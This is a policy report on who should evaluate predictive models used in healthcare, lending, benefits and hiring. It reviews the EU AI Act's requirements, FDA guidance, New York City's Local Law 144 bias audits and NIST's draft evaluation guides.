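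An insurer pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim, which is a serious weakness in sensitive domains. Suppose a model wrongly denies 1,000 people a benefit worth $2,000 each, and 1% of them discover the error and win compensation. The harm is $2 million, but the insurer pays only $20,000, so it would have no reason to spend $300,000 on an audit. Insurance is more promising for harm that people notice and can trace to the model, such as a failed medical device or a costly cyberattack.

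The organisations that use a model could also share the cost of the audit. If the 95 organisations that used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had split the cost of an AAL-1 audit, each would have paid about $3,200 to $6,300. Testing a single conventional model would probably cost less than auditing a frontier AI system. If the developer has to pay, a regulator can still choose the auditor at random from a licensed list, so that auditors can't get more work by being lenient.

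### When internal evaluation is enough

Requiring an outside evaluation of every model would waste scarce expertise and delay useful products. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They also accept that lighter audits may be appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less damage. An organisation can decide who should evaluate a prediction model by following these steps:

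1. **Severity.** If a wrong prediction can't seriously harm anyone's health, liberty, home or income, the developer's own evaluation is enough.
2. **Reversibility.** If serious harm is possible, but the person affected would notice the error and could get it corrected in time to prevent that harm, the developer's evaluation is still enough. It should publish its plan and results.
3. **Ability to check.** If the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, the organisation that will use the model should test it first. Its own test is enough if it has sufficient cases with known outcomes and also suffers when the model is wrong.
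4. **Everything else.** An evaluator with no stake in the result should hold the test data, set the method and publish the findings.

| Use | Serious harm? | Correctable in time? | Can the user check, and does it suffer from errors? | Who should evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | No | – | – | Developer |
| Predicting which travel claims need a receipt | Yes, for a low-paid worker who isn't repaid | Yes, by sending the receipt | – | Developer, with published results |
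| Sepsis alerts in a large hospital group | Yes | No | Largely | The hospital group |
| Sepsis alerts in a small hospital | Yes | No | Too few cases | Outside evaluator, shared with similar hospitals |
| Refusing loans | Yes | Seldom | Only for the loans it approves | Outside evaluator |
| Choosing benefit claimants for fraud investigation | Yes | Often too late | It suffers little from false accusations | Outside evaluator |

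Hospitals meet the requirement that users suffer from the model's errors better than many other users do. A hospital that misses sepsis has to treat a sicker patient and may face a lawsuit, so its interests are close to those of its patients. A benefits office loses little when it investigates an innocent claimant. A lender loses money on a bad loan, but it doesn't see what it lost by refusing a good borrower. The benefits office and the lender could both test a model competently and still overlook the errors that hurt other people most.

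It will sometimes be unclear whether a model needs an outside evaluator. Waiting for one may also harm people if the existing procedure is clearly worse than the model. While it arranges the evaluation, an organisation can run the model without using its predictions, or use them only for decisions that staff can easily reverse.

An organisation that can't arrange a fully independent evaluation should prioritise having someone else hold the test data and guaranteeing in advance that the results will be published. Together these greatly reduce the risk of leakage and selective reporting, regardless of who pays. A paid auditor who tests a model on their own cases, hidden from the developer, and must publish the result is therefore a better safeguard than an unpaid academic who analyses predictions chosen by the developer.

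## What laws and regulators require

Laws determine only some of an evaluator's choices. The broadest is the EU's AI Act, which covers sensitive uses of AI such as lending and policing. In the US, the FDA regulates medical devices, and New York City's Local Law 144 regulates tools that help employers choose staff. NIST has also drafted two voluntary guides, AI 800-2 and AI 200-2.

| Text | Applies to | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
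|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Credit, hiring, benefits, policing and others | In force; main duties start 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Medical devices and others | In force; main duties start 2 August 2028 | Yes |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Medical devices that use AI | Draft from January 2025 | No |
| Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion in New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes |
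| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models and AI agents | Draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | No |
| NIST AI 200-2 | AI systems of any kind | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | No |

### When the EU's rules begin

The AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts, and elections. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

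These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

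If a system is already on the EU market on the relevant date, the duties apply only after its design changes significantly. For example, if a company starts selling a credit model in November 2027, a bank could buy the same version in 2029 and the model would still not have to meet the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment leaves open whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change, which matters to a lender that retrains every quarter.

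A provider can also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document its reasons before release and show them to authorities on request. The Act rules out this exemption for systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health, behaviour or finances, so few models that make predictions about individuals could qualify.

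### What the AI Act says about test data

*Article 10* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups of people on whom the system will be used and reflect the place and setting of use. *Recital 67* (Mishcon de Reya text), one of the Act's explanatory notes, applies the same standard to the labels. If a system doesn't learn from data, for example because experts wrote its rules, the standard applies only to the test data.

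Providers must also state what their data are supposed to measure. This could help expose a poor stand-in for the outcome, such as health-care costs used to represent health needs. Providers must also look for biases and gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

Under the Act, the provider decides what is "sufficiently" representative. The Act sets no sampling method, minimum number of cases or maximum margin of error. For example, a provider can't tell from Article 10 whether the 50 rural cases in the kidney-disease collection would be enough. An evaluator can justify a sample size by first determining how large an error in each group would change the decision to use the model, then collecting enough cases to detect an error of that size.

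Under one provision, the data may meet the standard as individual datasets or in combination. This is sensible if one test set covers towns and another covers rural areas. But a provider might also argue that rural patients in its training data make up for their absence from the test data. Even if the law allowed that, the test would not measure how well the model works for rural patients.

To compare error rates between ethnic groups, an evaluator needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as a special category of data. Article 4a, which the amendment added, allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It also extends this permission to the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to other AI systems. Two of its conditions make an evaluation harder to check:

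- **No access for other parties.** A provider can't rely on this permission to give the ethnicity data to an outside evaluator, who would need another legal basis.
- **Deletion.** The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Nobody can then recalculate the results by ethnic group from the original records.

The provider can reduce the second problem by keeping counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, as long as the groups are large enough that the counts don't identify anyone.

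### Accuracy and records under the AI Act

*Article 15* (European Commission text) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life but sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use. It could, for instance, declare an AUROC of 0.82 without stating how many of a hospital's alerts would be false.

A single legal minimum for accuracy would not work well, because different uses need different levels of accuracy. A more useful rule would require providers to compare the system with the existing procedure and report the errors that matter to its users. Technical standards may eventually specify these details, and providers who follow officially recognised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)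 analyses Article 15 to inform these standards, because the article's legal terms do not correspond neatly to those used in machine-learning research.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically during use, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. These logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit or benefits model, the provider decides which events are relevant, so the log may lack what a rejected applicant would need to contest the decision.

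Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender that predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months, because the lender would delete its predictions before it could check them.

The technical documentation described in *Annex IV* (European Commission text) includes records of the evaluation. The table compares the annex's requirements with what a reader would need to trace a reported number.

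| Item | What Annex IV requires | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Main characteristics | How people entered the test set, each exclusion, a hash |
| Model | Version and its relation to earlier ones | A hash of the model file |
| Measures | The measures used and why they are appropriate | The code that calculated them |
| Predictions | Test logs | A file with every prediction and its label |
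| Results | Signed and dated test reports; accuracy for specific groups | Margins of error |

Providers prepare this documentation for the authorities and outside assessors, and the Act does not require them to publish it. A provider could therefore comply without giving patients, borrowers or independent researchers enough information to check its figures. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form of the documentation.

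### Who assesses a system under the AI Act

*Article 43* (European Commission text) of the AI Act requires providers to assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. When the Act requires an outside assessor, it is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU law.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit, hiring, benefits and all other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
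| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or the provider doesn't fully apply them | A notified body |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the safety law for that product requires |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs a notified body, a public supervisory authority acts as that body. Otherwise the provider may choose any notified body, which creates the usual conflict of interest of a company selecting its own auditor.

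Under the amendment, adding a high-risk AI system to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to involve a notified body. If the product's safety law lets the manufacturer do its own assessment by following recognised standards, it may still do so, provided it also follows standards that cover the AI Act's requirements. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body for software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, so many medical models will get an outside assessment anyway.

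Even then, the assessment may not include a new test of the model's predictions. The Act defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a system has met the Act's requirements (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider that assesses itself under *Annex VI* (Mishcon de Reya text) checks its own quality management and technical documentation. A notified body reviews the same things under Annex VII. It can get access to the test data and must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's, but it doesn't have to hold a hidden test set.

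The law permits self-assessment of some models that most need an independent evaluator, including those used to refuse loans or benefits. One argument for this is that notified bodies are scarce, and requiring them for every listed use could delay useful systems for years. The Act lets the Commission require notified bodies for more uses later, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. Until then, a bank or public authority that wants an independent test has to arrange one itself.

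### What the FDA asks of medical devices

US law requires the manufacturer of a new medical device to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective or, for most AI devices, that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA's most detailed advice on evidence for AI devices is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it published in January 2025. Its main recommendations on test data are:

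- **Separation.** Keep the test data independent of the development data, for example by collecting them at different clinical sites.
- **Representation.** Explain how the data represent the patients for whom the device is intended in the US, and describe the sites they came from.
- **Subgroups.** Report performance for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, as well as for all patients together.
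- **Labels.** Describe how experts or tests established the correct answers, and how uncertain those answers are.

None of this is binding. The document is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even final FDA guidance normally lets manufacturers use another approach that satisfies the law. Progress has been slow. The FDA had planned to publish the draft by September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

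Manufacturers still have good reason to follow the draft, because the FDA can ask for more evidence before it authorises a device. Some requirements for particular kinds of device are binding. For example, the federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 covers certain programs that help doctors find abnormalities in medical images, such as breast cancer in mammograms. It requires enough test cases from important groups, including patients with related diseases and images from different equipment, to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each group. This is more specific than Article 10 of the AI Act, although neither sets an exact number of cases.

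*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), another final but non-binding FDA document, explains how a manufacturer can get changes to a model authorised before release. The manufacturer describes each planned change, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test the new version and control the risks. It can then make the change without a new application. Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require another one. In both systems, the company should state in its plan where new test cases will come from, so that it doesn't test every update on the same ones.

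The FDA has not settled how to evaluate devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

FDA authorisation also doesn't show that a device improves patients' health, which trials have rarely measured, as Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

### Bias audits in New York City

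Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies in New York City may not use an automated tool to help choose people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The AI Act doesn't require an outside audit for hiring tools. Employers and agencies in the city must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

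The city's rules disqualify auditors who helped develop, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and of each combination of these. The main measure is the impact ratio:

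Impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose an employer's tool selects 100 of 500 men (20%) and 50 of 500 women (10%). The impact ratio for women is 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The impact ratio doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1, while a tool with a low ratio might be selecting qualified people correctly or might be biased. Distinguishing between those two possibilities would require data on how well people would do the job, which the audit doesn't require. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer above could publish its ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prevents it. The required calculations leave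 out age and disability.

The rules allow an audit to combine records from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose the other employers' records contain 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with 2,000 of each selected. Adding the employer above gives selection rates of 2,100/10,500 (20.0%) for men and 2,050/10,500 (19.5%) for women, and an impact ratio of 0.98. The combined figures would not show the large gap at that employer. If there aren't enough real records for a meaningful audit, the auditor may use other test data but must explain where those data came from.

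Auditors may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its size and selection rate. This avoids unreliable ratios based on a few people, but small groups may go without a proper check year after year. Combining several years of records would be better.

Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

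*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 people who worked in or around these audits. It concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because the law's definitions were unclear and auditors had trouble getting data.

Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

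Candidates seldom know that a tool rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations. A public register of every tool in use, including those that employers consider exempt, would let the city and researchers see which audits are missing.

### NIST's voluntary drafts

NIST's drafts give more practical advice on testing than most laws do, though they are not laws themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft AI 800-2, on testing language models and AI agents on fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The draft covers how to define a test's purpose, choose the tasks, run the test, and analyse and report the results. It is of little use for a conventional credit or sepsis model.

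NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) presents a four-stage method for designing an evaluation of any AI system, including conventional statistical models. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from what it wants to find out, then combines several tests, called events, to measure it. This flexibility suits organisations that want to know how a system affects their work, but they have to choose their own test data and standard of success.

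The most important public criticism of AI 800-2 for sensitive domains is that it gives too little guidance on discrimination. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups ask NIST to recommend testing whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and whether its results are worse for some groups even when it applies the same rules to everyone. They also want stricter standards for high-stakes uses, with results reported for each protected group and monitoring after release.

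The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas according to race. It found that the most important decisions came at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who doesn't look for steering can follow every later step correctly and still miss it. People who checked the raw data by hand also found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

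The letter's central criticism is convincing, but some of its requests go beyond what a voluntary guide to automated tests can do. For example, NIST can't require monitoring after release. It's also unclear how many others share these concerns, because NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2.

A buyer can turn voluntary guidance into an obligation by writing it into a contract. A city buying a model to help allocate housing could require the vendor to follow the relevant parts of AI 200-2, report errors for each protected group, and let an evaluator chosen by the city test the model on local cases. It could also require the vendor to keep the predictions and logs until the outcomes are known, instead of relying on the six-month minimum in the AI Act.
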